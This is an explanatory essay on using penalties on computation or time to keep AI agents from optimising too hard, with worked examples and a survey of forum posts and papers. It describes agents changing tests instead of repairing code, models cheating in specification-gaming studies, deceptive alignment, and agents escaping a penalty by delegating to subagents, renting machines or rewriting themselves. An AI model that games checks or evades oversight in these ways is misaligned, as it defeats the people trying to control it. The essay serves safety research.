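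A computation penalty gives this AI a reason to stop searching. Once it has a plan with a 0.999 chance of success, further search can add at most 0.001 to that chance. Hay and colleagues proved a general limit which implies that the AI should then search for at most 0.001/c more steps on average, where c is the penalty per step. That is ten steps if c is 0.0001, but a million if c is a billionth.

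If the AI finds an extreme plan within its first few steps, the computation penalty gives it no reason to choose a modest one instead.

### A world of 1,011 plans

An invented world shows how the price can determine whether an agent finds a harmful plan.

| Plan | Number of plans | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Honest improvement | 10 | 0.9 |
| Harmful | 1 | 1.0 |

The agent draws plans at random, with a penalty of c per draw, and may draw the same plan twice. It can always go back to the best plan it has drawn. It knows how common each score is, but not that the plan scoring 1.0 is harmful. Without a plan it gets nothing, so it draws at least once unless c is above the average score, about 0.80.

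If its best plan so far scores 0.8, the expected gain from one more draw is

(10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2)/1,011 ≈ 0.0012

If its best plan scores 0.9, only the harmful plan can improve on it, and the expected gain is

(1 × 0.1)/1,011 ≈ 0.0001

As with the ticket machine, looking one step ahead gives the best stopping rule, so the agent's behaviour changes at these two prices.

| Price c | What the agent does | Average number of draws | Chance of choosing the harmful plan |
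|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 to 0.80 | Keeps its first plan | 1 | 1 in 1,011, or about 0.1% |
| 0.0001 to 0.0012 | Stops at the first plan that scores above 0.8 | 92 | 1 in 11, or about 9% |
| Below 0.0001 | Searches until it finds the harmful plan | 1,011 | Certain |

A strong penalty makes harm unlikely, but it also makes any benefit from searching unlikely, because the agent ends up with an ordinary plan about 99% of the time. Under a moderate penalty, the agent finds a real improvement ten times out of eleven. Whether people should accept the risk of the harmful plan depends on how bad that plan is. If the other plans' scores are accurate and the harmful plan is really worth −1, people get 0.80 on average under the strong penalty and 0.73 under the moderate one. If the harmful plan is worth −100, the averages are 0.70 and −8.3. The moderate penalty is better for people only if the harmful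 plan is worth more than −0.2.

More generally, an agent that draws plans at random until one reaches its stopping threshold is equally likely to choose any plan at or above that threshold, so the chance of harm is the share of those plans that are harmful. In the middle range, ten honest plans and one harmful one always meet the threshold, so raising the penalty from 0.0002 to 0.001 doesn't shorten the search or make harm less likely.

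A penalty can be both useful and safe only if harmful plans are much harder to find than useful ones. Suppose there are h honest improvements for every harmful plan, with the same scores as before. In the middle range, the chance of harm is 1 in h + 1, and the highest penalty is h + 2 times the lowest. With 1,000 honest improvements per harmful plan, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,001, and the designer can misjudge the penalty by a factor of hundreds. With only one, the chance of harm is 1 in 2, and the highest penalty in the range is three times the lowest.

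### Harmful plans that are quick to find

Some harmful plans are simple. If the agent in this world tries the simplest plans first, and the harmful one is the simplest, it finds that plan on its first draw. No other plan scores higher, so it stops there. It behaves the same way with a penalty of 0.5 as with one of 0.00001, and only a penalty high enough to prevent all search would stop it from finding the plan.

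A computation penalty can even make a harmful strategy more attractive. Suppose a programming agent has to make a faulty program pass its tests. It expects to need 60 steps of search to work out a proper repair, which would score 1.0, but only five to work out how to change the tests so that the program always passes, which would score 0.9. Without a penalty, the repair scores higher. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the repair scores 0.4 and changing the tests scores 0.85. Changing the tests is the highest-scoring option at any penalty above about 0.0018 per step, until the penalty is so high that doing nothing scores higher.

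Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, based their method for detecting cheating in language models on the premise that exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the task. They put the loopholes into their training tasks themselves, so their experiments don't show how common easy loopholes are elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games became harder. This fits the programming example, where how attractive it is to change the tests depends on how much search a proper repair would take.

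Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested more directly whether longer reasoning leads to more cheating. They gave language models eight kinds of task in which a model could score highly by doing something the developers and users did not intend. In one, the model had to complete a set of written tasks, but one of the task files was empty. The model could report the problem or invent an answer that would pass a loose automatic check. In another, it could reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

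All six models in this comparison cheated more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. But each model cheated less with more reasoning on at least one task. In the sales task, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

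The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting, so a penalty on reasoning could hardly have prevented that cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that did not require strong abilities so that they could compare weaker and stronger models. Their results may therefore understate how much reasoning contributes to more complicated exploits. The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning directly, and a model penalized for each token might behave differently.

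A plan can also take little search to find and still have very large effects. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that can think for the equivalent of only about ten seconds at a time. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by the next day, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas and for code to carry them out, then runs the code. The user doesn't run the program, but the story imagines what might have happened if they had, with the program starting more and more copies of the model that organise themselves into a much larger search. The story is fiction and many of its steps might fail, but it clearly illustrates a harmful plan that a penalty on the original search would not exclude.

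### A penalty on elapsed time

A proposal from an online forum on AI alignment penalises time instead of computation. The agent chooses both a plan and a finishing time T, and maximises

U(T) − λT

where U(T) is the value of the state of the world at time T and λ is the penalty per unit of time. Time runs from the moment the agent starts to plan, so the penalty covers both the search and the execution of the plan. It also still applies if the agent gives its computation to another machine.

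U must have an upper limit, U_max, and a lower limit, U_min. If the agent stops immediately, it gets at least U_min. A plan that takes time T gives it at most U_max − λT, so the agent should never choose a finishing time later than

T_max = (U_max − U_min)/λ

If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.001 per hour, the limit is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If λ is a millionth per hour, the limit is a million hours, or about 114 years. The agent would then accept a delay of up to 900 hours to raise its chance of painting a car pink from 0.999 to 0.9999.

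The argument for the penalty is that designers probably cannot specify a goal perfectly, but an agent under less pressure to optimise can do acceptably well with a goal that is nearly right. Letting the agent choose T also spares the designer from predicting how long the task will take. But the designer still has to choose λ, and one reader asked how anyone could do that safely. Another remarked that a large enough λ makes the AI "safe and useless". The proposal gives no method for finding a λ that is large enough to make the AI safe but small enough to keep it useful.

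An agent penalized for time may also choose a more harmful plan because it is faster. One reply gives the example of an AI that must build a widget. Ordering the parts normally takes a few weeks. Taking control of nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom would be faster, because the factory's workers would then work without rest. Suppose the widget is worth 1, the normal order takes 504 hours and the ransom takes 24. At a λ of 0.001 per hour, the order is worth 0.496 after the penalty and the ransom is worth 0.976. If λ is raised to between about 0.002 and 0.042 per hour, only the ransom is still worthwhile, and above that range the AI does nothing.

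One reader also objected that the agent isn't mild, because it still picks the plan with the highest value out of all the plans and finishing times it can consider. The same reader suggested a partial answer, which is that a long search takes time, so the penalty should discourage it. It is unclear, though, how much control the agent would have over its own search, and the effect would be tiny for a fast computer. If the agent examines a million plans per second and λ is 0.001 per hour, the penalty per plan is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In the world of 1,011 plans, the agent always finds the harmful plan even when the penalty per plan is much larger than that.

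Another answer is that an agent has a reason to avoid searching for unusually high scores, even without a penalty, if it expects them to be errors. If the agent in the world of 1,011 plans believed that a score of 1.0 was really worth 0.5 on average, it would never choose that plan over an ordinary one. This works only if the agent has a good idea of where its measure fails, and Arbital questions that assumption.

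Another version of the proposal rewards the agent for being off at time T and for leaving the world in a state that a person who sees the result judges acceptable. According to one reply, an AI might normally have an incentive to deceive this person but might find honesty easier when it has little time. This again assumes that the harmful option takes longer. According to another reply, the world could look acceptable at time T while something the AI set up earlier goes on to cause harm.

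### Looking for a safe price

Researchers who study penalties on an AI's side effects have suggested starting with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weakening it slowly until the AI does something useful. A designer could set the penalty on computation the same way. In the world of 1,011 plans, the agent starts to act when the penalty falls below about 0.80. If a score of 0.8 is good enough, the designer can stop there and accept a 1 in 1,011 chance of harm.

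If the designer needs a score of 0.9, the procedure is much less safe. It leads to the middle range, where each trial has a 1 in 11 chance of harm. Five trials in that range would all end well 62% of the time, so the designer could easily conclude that the penalty was safe. Unless the trials take place in a simulation, the trial that reveals the problem may also cause real harm.

A penalty that is safe for one task may not be safe for another. Suppose the designer sets the penalty c at 0.0015, which is high enough that the agent keeps its first plan. If another task has the same plans but ten times as much at stake, the penalties at which the agent's behaviour changes are also ten times as high, about 0.012 and 0.001. With c still at 0.0015, the agent now searches until it finds an improvement, and the chance of harm rises from 1 in 1,011 to 1 in 11.

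*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* lists the strength of the penalty as an open question and warns that small changes to it may cause sudden changes in behaviour. In this world, cutting the penalty from 0.00011 to 0.00009 raises the chance of harm from 9% to 100%.

Gui and colleagues divided their public data into two halves. In one half, they compared the average true quality of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average for all 32. If the top four were worse, they used that half to choose a smaller maximum number of candidates, then tested it on the other half. The comparison reliably predicted where a limit would help. A designer could use the same comparison to choose a computation penalty, because an agent that stops at a threshold also takes a plan from near the top of the ranking.

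The method needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easier for a mathematics problem than for a plan whose effects last for years. It also cannot show that searches longer than those in the data would be safe. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed errors, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theory shows that it must eventually fall. So a designer who tests an agent under one penalty learns little about how it would behave under a much smaller one.

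### Lazy agents and repeated chances of harm

The forum post *Laziness in AI* proposes a penalty on hard work in general. It argues that most people don't try to take over the world because they dislike hard work and prefer comfort, and that an AI with human-level intelligence could be similar. At any time, half of the AI's remaining utility would depend on not working above some threshold during the next hour. If the AI stayed within the limit, it would secure 50% of its total utility after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

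This schedule makes rest steadily less valuable. After seven hours, the remaining rewards for laziness total 1/128, or about 0.008, of the original amount. If the AI's task is worth 0.01 on the same scale, the AI could rest for seven hours and then work as hard as it liked forever. To prevent this, a designer would have to keep the penalty for each hour of hard work large compared with the value of the task.

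In the comments, one reader suggests measuring work by the energy each goal requires. An AI that values smiles would then speak kindly to people instead of wiring up their facial muscles, which would take far more energy. The reader also suggests minimising the computation used in planning, so that the AI prefers simple plans, which people might find easier to understand and respond to. Both suggestions discourage harmful plans that are laborious, but changing the tests of a faulty program is simple and takes little energy, though a person who looked at that plan might at least recognise it quickly.

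Another reply objects that a lazy AI could not do anything especially complex or clever and would still have some chance of doing serious harm. Even a small chance adds up over many actions. In the world of 1,011 plans, an agent that keeps its first plan has about a 0.1% chance of harm per task, but after about 700 independent tasks it is more likely than not to have chosen the harmful plan at least once. In the middle range, that takes only eight tasks.

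The reply extends the argument to harm that takes several steps. Suppose an AI needs ten particular actions to build a bomb, and each action it takes has a 0.1% chance of being the next one it needs. The chance that its next ten actions are all the right ones is 1 in 10³⁰. But the AI can take other actions in between. If none of them undo the work and nobody notices the half-built bomb, it will finish after 10,000 actions on average. Monitoring between actions could therefore make a large difference.

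*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* applies similar reasoning to the penalty itself. Some of the highest-scoring plans may free the agent from the penalty, for example by moving its computation elsewhere. While the penalty works, it offers some protection, because the agent tends to take the first plan that is good enough, and most such plans may be harmless. But if the agent has the same small chance of escaping at every step, it will almost certainly escape eventually. To keep the total chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, the chance at each step must be below about 1 in 100,000. After a full escape, the agent no longer has a reason to stop at a plan that is good enough, so a single unlucky choice could affect every later search.

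## What counts as computation, and how an agent can shift it elsewhere

An agent's chance of avoiding its penalty depends partly on what the penalty counts. In the examples so far, it has counted the plans the agent examines, but real machines have no built-in way to count plans. A designer has to measure something else, such as processor operations, changes in memory, electricity or time, and each of these measures misses some of the agent's thinking.

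### Operations, bit-flips, energy and time

An agent's operations are the easiest form of computation to count. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* favours a penalty on computation partly because developers can already train neural networks with one, as in adaptive computation time and later methods such as PonderNet. But counting only the agent's own operations misses work done on other machines or before the count began. For example, an agent that looks up an answer someone calculated last year uses almost no operations. The post leaves open how to treat the computation used in training.

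The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggested penalising every bit-flip in the system, meaning every change of a binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. He was replying to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a 2022 forum post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for design principles that would stop an AI with a limited task from destroying the world. The penalty could be very small at first but get steeper quickly. It applies whatever the digit represents, so it also covers the effort of deciding whether to search, which a penalty per plan leaves out. But it covers only bit-flips inside the system, and the designer still has to define where the system ends.

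Kulveit gives no formula for the rising penalty, but the ticket machine shows what such a penalty could do. Suppose the first ticket costs 0.00005 and the price doubles with every ticket.

| Tickets already drawn | Price of the next ticket | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.0032 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.0256 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.2048 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.8192 | Always stop |

The player becomes less demanding as the search goes on and never draws more than 14 tickets. At a constant price of 0.00005, they would draw 100 on average, with no maximum. A steeply rising penalty therefore puts a hard limit on search whenever the possible gain is bounded.

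It also increases the benefit of splitting the work. One player who draws 14 tickets incurs a penalty of about 0.82, while two players who draw seven each incur a combined penalty of about 0.013. A single agent could get the same reduction if its count restarted with each task and it could divide a long task into short ones.

Energy is easy to measure from outside with a meter on the power supply. One contributor to Yudkowsky's thread proposed simple external devices that would cut an AI's power if its consumption rose unexpectedly. An energy penalty covers motors as well as processors, but it weakens as hardware becomes more efficient. If the agent moves to a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation, it can do ten times as much search for the same penalty.

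A reader of *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggested penalising the use of negentropy, roughly a physical system's capacity to do useful work, and argued that this would make the agent "genuinely bounded". In ordinary computing, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Present chips use far more than this minimum, so more efficient hardware could do much more search with the same energy.

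The forum proposal to maximise U(T) − λT penalises physical time. Its author expected this to leave fewer loopholes than counting clock ticks or operations. The author also claimed that it covers delegation, where another process or agent does the computation. An agent that delegates a search still has to wait for the answer.

That claim holds only if the search takes as long elsewhere. Suppose an agent's search covers 100 million plans, and its machine examines a million an hour and draws one kilowatt.

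| How the agent does the search | Plans examined on its own machine | Energy used by its own machine | Elapsed time | Energy used anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 million | 100 kWh | 100 hours | 100 kWh |
| Alone, on a chip ten times as efficient | 100 million | 10 kWh | 100 hours | 10 kWh |
| Hands everything to one similar machine | Almost none | Almost none | 100 hours | 100 kWh |
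| Shares the work with 99 similar machines | 1 million | 1 kWh | 1 hour | 100 kWh |

A time penalty discourages an agent from handing its whole search to another machine as much as from searching alone. But it gives the agent a strong reason to rent 99 more machines and split the search among them. Measuring energy use everywhere would capture the work in both cases, but someone would then have to decide which energy use to attribute to the agent.

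One reader of the time-penalty proposal suggested letting the agent choose a region of space and time, and penalising the agent for the region's size. The reader wanted to make the proposal compatible with relativity, but the change might also discourage an agent from spreading its work over many machines. The agent could still try to use machines outside the region.

Work can also continue after the agent's time stops being counted. Another reader objected that the agent's best policy might be to create a powerful subagent to work towards its goal, then turn itself off almost immediately. The reader suggested rewarding the agent only for what it has achieved by time T.

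### Deciding on a plan and carrying it out

The objective V(p) − c × N penalises only search, but it is often hard to tell where search ends and execution begins. A delivery robot might choose the plan "drive to the junction and work out the rest there". If the penalty covers only computation before the robot moves, this plan avoids most of the penalty. If it also covers planning on the road, the designer has to separate planning from steering and obstacle avoidance, even though one program may do all three.

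The author of *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* therefore expects that a practical penalty would cover all of the agent's computation. The objective would become

V(p) − c × (N + M(p))

where M(p) is the computation needed to carry out plan p. The N steps of search reduce every candidate's score equally, but M(p) differs from plan to plan, so a general penalty also changes which plan the agent prefers.

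Suppose a robot has to cross a car park. A fixed path is worth 80 and takes 100 steps of computation. Watching for pedestrians all the way is worth 90 and takes 2,100 steps. With a penalty on search alone, the robot prefers to watch for pedestrians. With a penalty of 0.01 on every step of computation, the fixed path scores 79 and watching scores 69, so the robot takes the fixed path. A designer who chose 0.01 to keep searches short would have to reduce it below 0.005 to make the robot watch again, which would also make it search for longer.

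The post suggests designing systems so that every plan takes little computation to carry out, or so that all plans take about the same amount. The penalty would still favour simple plans, because they probably take less computation to reason about. This may be fine, but it makes it harder to control how long the agent searches without also changing what it prefers. The effect on the agent's abilities could be large if the penalty has to be high to keep its search mild.

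A general penalty may also give the agent a reason to turn itself off. The post describes an agent that must solve increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. Suppose each puzzle is worth 1 point, the first takes 100 steps, the second 200, and so on. At a penalty of 0.003 per step, the agent should solve three puzzles and stop, because the penalty for the fourth would be 1.2. If staying on takes computation, it should then switch itself off. At 0.02 per step, the penalty for the first puzzle would be 2, so the agent should give up at once.

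### Giving the work to another optimiser

Building another optimiser can be a low-effort plan. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 steps of search to find a plan with a value of 1, but only 20 steps to write a program that does the same search on someone else's computer.

| Penalty per step | Net value of searching itself | Net value of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
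| 0.001 | 0 | 0.98 |

If the penalty doesn't count computation on the other computer, the agent should delegate at any of these penalty rates, and raising the penalty makes delegation more attractive. Arbital compares this with people who get lazy and build an AI to do their work because building it takes only limited effort.

In the forum post *The subagent problem is really hard*, Stuart Armstrong points out that an AI limited to a certain number of computer cycles can create a subagent without that limit. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, he adds that a limit on negentropy tends to fail in the same way. Turning off the original AI would then do little good, because its subagents could carry on.

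Delegation has drawbacks for the agent. The agent may find it hard to make a successor that has all of its abilities but not the penalty. If this requires a new training run, the agent has to ensure that the successor shares its goals, which is the problem its own designers faced. People may also notice a new training run more easily than a few extra steps of search. These obstacles matter less if the agent can copy its program and delete the penalty, or rent an existing optimiser.

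The obvious fix is to penalise the agent for its subagents' computation as well. A reader of *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* thought that extending the penalty to every agent the original agent creates or helps to create would be hard and might limit its abilities, but could probably be done. The post's author is less hopeful. The penalty would have to cover thinking that the agent delegates, but not all future thinking by people.

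It is hard to decide which computation the penalty should cover. For example, an AI tutor that teaches a student statistics causes years of further thinking. If the penalty covers all the thinking it causes, the tutor can score higher by teaching less, or by giving answers that leave the student nothing to work out. If the penalty covers only programs that the tutor writes, the tutor can assign its own search to the student as homework.

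Armstrong argues that any imperfect definition of a subagent gives the AI a reason to create one that falls just outside it. For example, designers might require that the AI's influence end if the AI stops, so that no subagent could carry on its work. The AI could meet this requirement by creating powerful subagents that work freely while it runs but carefully undo their previous influence if it is destroyed.

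He also considers defining a subagent by how much information it processes. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy will be asleep when someone announces the correct door, but it can program a robot to act in its place. The robot has a 1% chance of success if it picks a door at random, but succeeds every time if it listens to the announcement. The difference between these success rates could measure how much of Clippy's information processing the robot is doing.

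Armstrong then adds a guard. A robot with a neutron bomb could kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon would have to aim, and one with no weapon would have to persuade or trick the guard. These methods need different amounts of information processing, so Armstrong suggests using such cases to build a scale, from a robot that opens a random door to one that Clippy controls directly. He doubts this will work without another idea. One difficulty is that the robot with the bomb is extremely dangerous but needs the least information processing to remove the guard.

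Other proposals restrict the agent's actions instead of measuring the computation it delegates. Armstrong suggests limiting the AI's outputs to a specific set, so that it cannot create a subagent. Kulveit's list includes a penalty on acquiring resources, based on mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the state of one thing from the state of another. High mutual information between the AI and distant parts of the world would suggest that the AI had been changing them. The penalty could discourage an AI from taking over distant machines, but perhaps not from using one in the same room.

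According to another list in Yudkowsky's thread, plans should avoid outsourcing work to other agents and use no more computation than they need. Its author meant these principles to guide designers, and warned that some would be dangerous as goals for the system itself.

### Whether an imperfect penalty can protect itself

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* accepts that designers will probably never close all of these loopholes. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. The paper's main argument, which has five premises, is that a flawed penalty may still make the agent less likely to use the loopholes.

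1. Mistakes in an agent's goal do less damage if the agent optimises less hard.
2. An embedded agent's thinking is part of the world, so its utility function can refer to that thinking.
3. A penalty on thinking can lead an agent that maximises expected utility to settle for a plan that is good enough.
4. Any penalty that people can write will have loopholes, and some of the agent's highest-scoring plans will use them.
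5. Even a flawed penalty can shorten the agent's search at first, before it has escaped.

The penalty makes the agent less likely to find and choose a plan that avoids the penalty, so it partly protects both itself and the rest of the agent's goal.

In the ticket machine example, suppose one plan in 5,000 frees the agent from the penalty and scores high enough for the agent to accept it. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent examines five plans on average before it acts, so it has a 0.1% chance of escaping in each task. With a penalty of 0.005, it examines ten, and the chance doubles to 0.2%. With no penalty, it would search until it found the best plan available. The higher penalty therefore provides some protection.

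According to the post, this protection requires a low standard for a good-enough plan and plenty of plans that meet it without delegation. As with other harmful plans, a short search also offers little protection if delegation is one of the first ideas the agent considers.

Planning ahead weakens the argument further. With a penalty of 0.02 per plan examined, the agent's net value averages 0.8 per task, while without the penalty it could get close to 1. A full escape is therefore worth about 0.2 for every remaining task, or 200 over 1,000 tasks. If the agent knows that one plan in 5,000 is an escape, examining one more plan brings an expected gain of 200/5,000, or 0.04. This is twice the penalty, so the agent should keep looking. With fewer than 500 tasks left, the chance of finding an escape does not by itself justify examining another plan. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent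 that handles few tasks, looks only one task ahead, or doesn't know that escapes exist.

The second premise conflicts with some other safety advice. The list in Yudkowsky's thread that warns against outsourcing also recommends that an AI avoid reasoning about or changing its own hardware. A computation penalty in the utility function gives the AI a direct interest in its hardware, and so a possible reason to tamper with it. The post acknowledges that embeddedness can lead to unwanted behaviour, including self-preservation and acquiring resources for self-improvement, but its aim is to use embeddedness to make agents safer.

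The post's author also objects that even a small chance of escape adds up over many steps. With a chance of 0.1% per step, the total is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

over 1,000 steps, and more than 99% over 5,000. With a chance of 0.01% per step, the total over 1,000 steps is still about 10%. The author concludes that the agent would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps, or some other technique to keep it mild.

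Partial escapes make this worse, because each one weakens the penalty and so makes the next more likely. Suppose each escape in the ticket machine moves three-quarters of the agent's remaining computation to a machine that the penalty doesn't cover. Each plan then incurs a quarter of its former penalty, so the agent examines twice as many plans, and its chance of another escape doubles. The first escape takes 1,000 steps on average, the second 500 more, and the third another 250. Five escapes take about 1,940 steps on average, compared with 5,000 if the chance had stayed at 0.1% per step.

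Designers could slow this process by regularly inspecting the agent and restoring the full penalty, unless the agent had already built something that would survive inspection. The post's author calls the whole argument rough and exploratory, and doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mild optimisation in real agents.

### Keeping the penalty through self-modification

An agent that can change its own program might deliberately remove the penalty. For an embedded agent, changing its own program is much like building a successor, because in both cases it chooses what kind of system will do the thinking in future. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change how it makes decisions.

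Arbital argues that satisficers lack this property. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Turning itself into a maximiser, which looks for the highest expected utility, would probably meet that standard. The standard allows the AI to keep its current way of deciding but also allows others, so it doesn't ensure that the AI stays mild.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that a satisficer able to modify itself will tend to become a maximiser. His example is an AI that wants an expected nine paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten. A maximiser would reach this target at least as reliably. One reader replied that a satisficer aware of the drawbacks of maximising would have a reason not to change. Another thought the more likely problem was that the satisficer would build a maximising helper, which might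 carry on unsupervised after the satisficer was content.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that an agent with a computation penalty might be reflectively stable by default. Its mild search already maximises its expected utility, so it doesn't need a separate rule for settling for less.

Whether an agent can avoid the penalty by handing its search to a successor depends on whether the penalty also applies to the successor's computation. Suppose an agent in the ticket machine faces a penalty of 0.02 per plan and could replace itself with a successor that keeps searching until it finds a plan worth at least 0.99. The table ignores the effort of building the successor.

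| Choice | Average plan value | Average penalty | Net value to the current agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current program | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Build the successor, if its search is penalised | 0.995 | 2 | −1.005 |
| Build the successor, if its search is not penalised | 0.995 | 0 | 0.995 |

The agent has a strong reason to stay as it is if the penalty covers the successor, and a reason to build the successor if it doesn't. A satisficer that accepts any plan worth at least 0.8 would accept all three choices.

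The post's claim comes from a model in which the penalty is perfectly specified and the agent chooses only whether to examine another plan, so it cannot modify itself or delegate. Arbital assumes an agent that can do both, in a world where adding a maximising step is often as easy as adding a mild one.

The post and Arbital also differ on what has to stay the same. The post's agent may keep its objective without staying mild, because how long it searches depends on the penalty for each plan it considers relative to what is at stake. If the penalty is proportional to the energy used, for example, a chip that uses a hundredth of the energy would make the agent in the ticket machine search ten times as long, with no change to its objective. Arbital's requirement is that the mildness itself lasts, so that an AI would not regard building a powerful optimiser as a mild plan.

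## Training that favours programs which compute less

Developers who penalise computation during training are selecting among programs, and the program they select may not represent the penalty. Such a program has no penalty to avoid, unlike an agent that weighs the benefit of each search against a penalty for computing.

Favouring programs that compute less might also remove those with hidden aims. A program could perform well in training only because it has worked out that its developers would otherwise change it, then pursue a different goal once they no longer can. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. Behavioural tests may miss it because the program behaves well on purpose. But working out that it should behave well takes computation, so penalising computation in training might favour honest programs.

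### The speed prior

The idea takes its name from the speed prior, a probability distribution for predicting sequences of symbols that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002. The earlier Solomonoff prior gives each program that could have produced a sequence a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. *The New AI* explains that the speed prior is based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest.

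Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give a simple version:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

The sum covers every program p that prints the sequence x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Each program therefore has a cost in bits of

|p| + log₂ t(p, x)

and each extra bit of cost halves its weight. A 1,000-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, costs 1,020 bits. A 990-bit program that runs for 2²⁹ steps costs 1,019, so it has twice the weight even though it takes 512 times as long.

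This is a very weak penalty on running time. Adding 100 bits to a program, about a dozen characters of text, increases the penalty as much as running it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times longer. Filan and colleagues show that length counts twice in Schmidhuber's original version, so adding 100 bits is equivalent to running 2²⁰⁰ times longer.

A penalty of c per step discourages long computations much more than the speed prior does. Going from one million steps to two million adds a million times c to the penalty, whereas under the speed prior it adds one bit, the same as going from one step to two. Forum writers often use "speed prior" for any training preference for programs that compute less. The argument about hidden aims depends heavily on which form of preference they mean.

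### Why a hidden aim takes extra computation

*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of forum writing on the speed prior, conjectures that if a set of tasks does not require deception, the fastest program that solves them to a given standard is not deceptive. The review argues by analogy that an employee who simply wants to do what the boss asks has less to think about than one who also considers how the work will be judged and whether it could lead to taking the boss's job.

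The review also summarises Paul Colognese's argument about misbehaviour in general. He defines misbehaviour as any computation that does not help the program perform well on its training tasks, from plotting an escape to idling. If two programs solve the tasks in the same way but one also misbehaves, the misbehaving program computes more and so receives a larger computation penalty.

The argument has two limits. If a program cheats by changing the tests it is supposed to pass, its measured performance improves, so the cheating falls outside Colognese's definition. A penalty may favour such a program because cheating is quicker. The argument also requires that training can find the honest program. Colognese accepts that if the range of programs is too narrow, the fastest one that performs well may still misbehave.

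*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three kinds of program.

| Program | What it stores | Extra work on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to what training rewards | None |
| Slow deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Works out that it has to pass training, and what training rewards |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals | Checks whether it is still in training |

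The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so penalties on length and time both favour the honest program. The slow deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but takes longer to run. Whether training favours it over the honest program depends on how much extra time carries the same penalty as one bit of length. The post argues that storing a fact usually adds a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because rediscovery means searching through wrong answers, but its author calls this intuition vague.

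The speed prior would often favour the slow deceptive program, because it adds only one bit of penalty for each doubling of running time. If the deceptive program's simpler goal saves ten bits, its total penalty is lower than the honest program's unless its extra reasoning makes it run more than 1,024 times as long. Reasoning that adds a tenth to the running time adds only 0.14 bits. To favour the honest program, training would have to put far more weight on time than the speed prior does.

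One reader of the post also questioned its description of a program as a general planning ability with a separate goal attached. Developers do not know how to train the ability without the goal, and if the two are entangled, it is harder to estimate how many bits a simpler goal would save.

### Average time and worst-case time

Developers could penalise a program for its average computation across its training tasks or for its longest computation on any single task. Colognese prefers the average. In this invented example, two programs solve the same four tasks.

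| Task | Steps used by honest program | Steps used by misbehaving program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | 425 | 575 |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A penalty on the maximum number of steps is the same for both programs. The hardest task needs 1,000 steps, so a program can use up to 1,000 steps on each easier task without increasing the penalty. A penalty on the average increases with every extra step.

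A penalty on average computation still does little to prevent rare misbehaviour. A program that spends 1,000 steps plotting on one task in a million raises its average by only 0.001 steps. A program that can remember things between tasks can also work out a plan once and reuse it, which adds just as little to the average. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* therefore recommends against giving systems memory that lasts between training episodes. An average-time penalty also pushes training towards lookup tables, which makes programs less general. Colognese suggests testing programs on new kinds of task during training to counter this.

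Developers could apply an average-time penalty by letting a network make several passes over a task and penalising the average number of passes, much as adaptive computation time does. They could also add outputs to the network's earlier layers and reward it for answering early. Colognese points out that an already deceptive program might sabotage its own early layers to get more computation time.

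*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests training the network with a few passes and adding more only if it performs badly. This limits worst-case time, and it relies on an honest program becoming good enough before a deceptive one does. If the honest program needs 10 passes and the deceptive one needs 11, going from 8 to 12 makes both possible. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that the increments probably couldn't be fine enough, and that the repeated training would probably take too much computation to be competitive.

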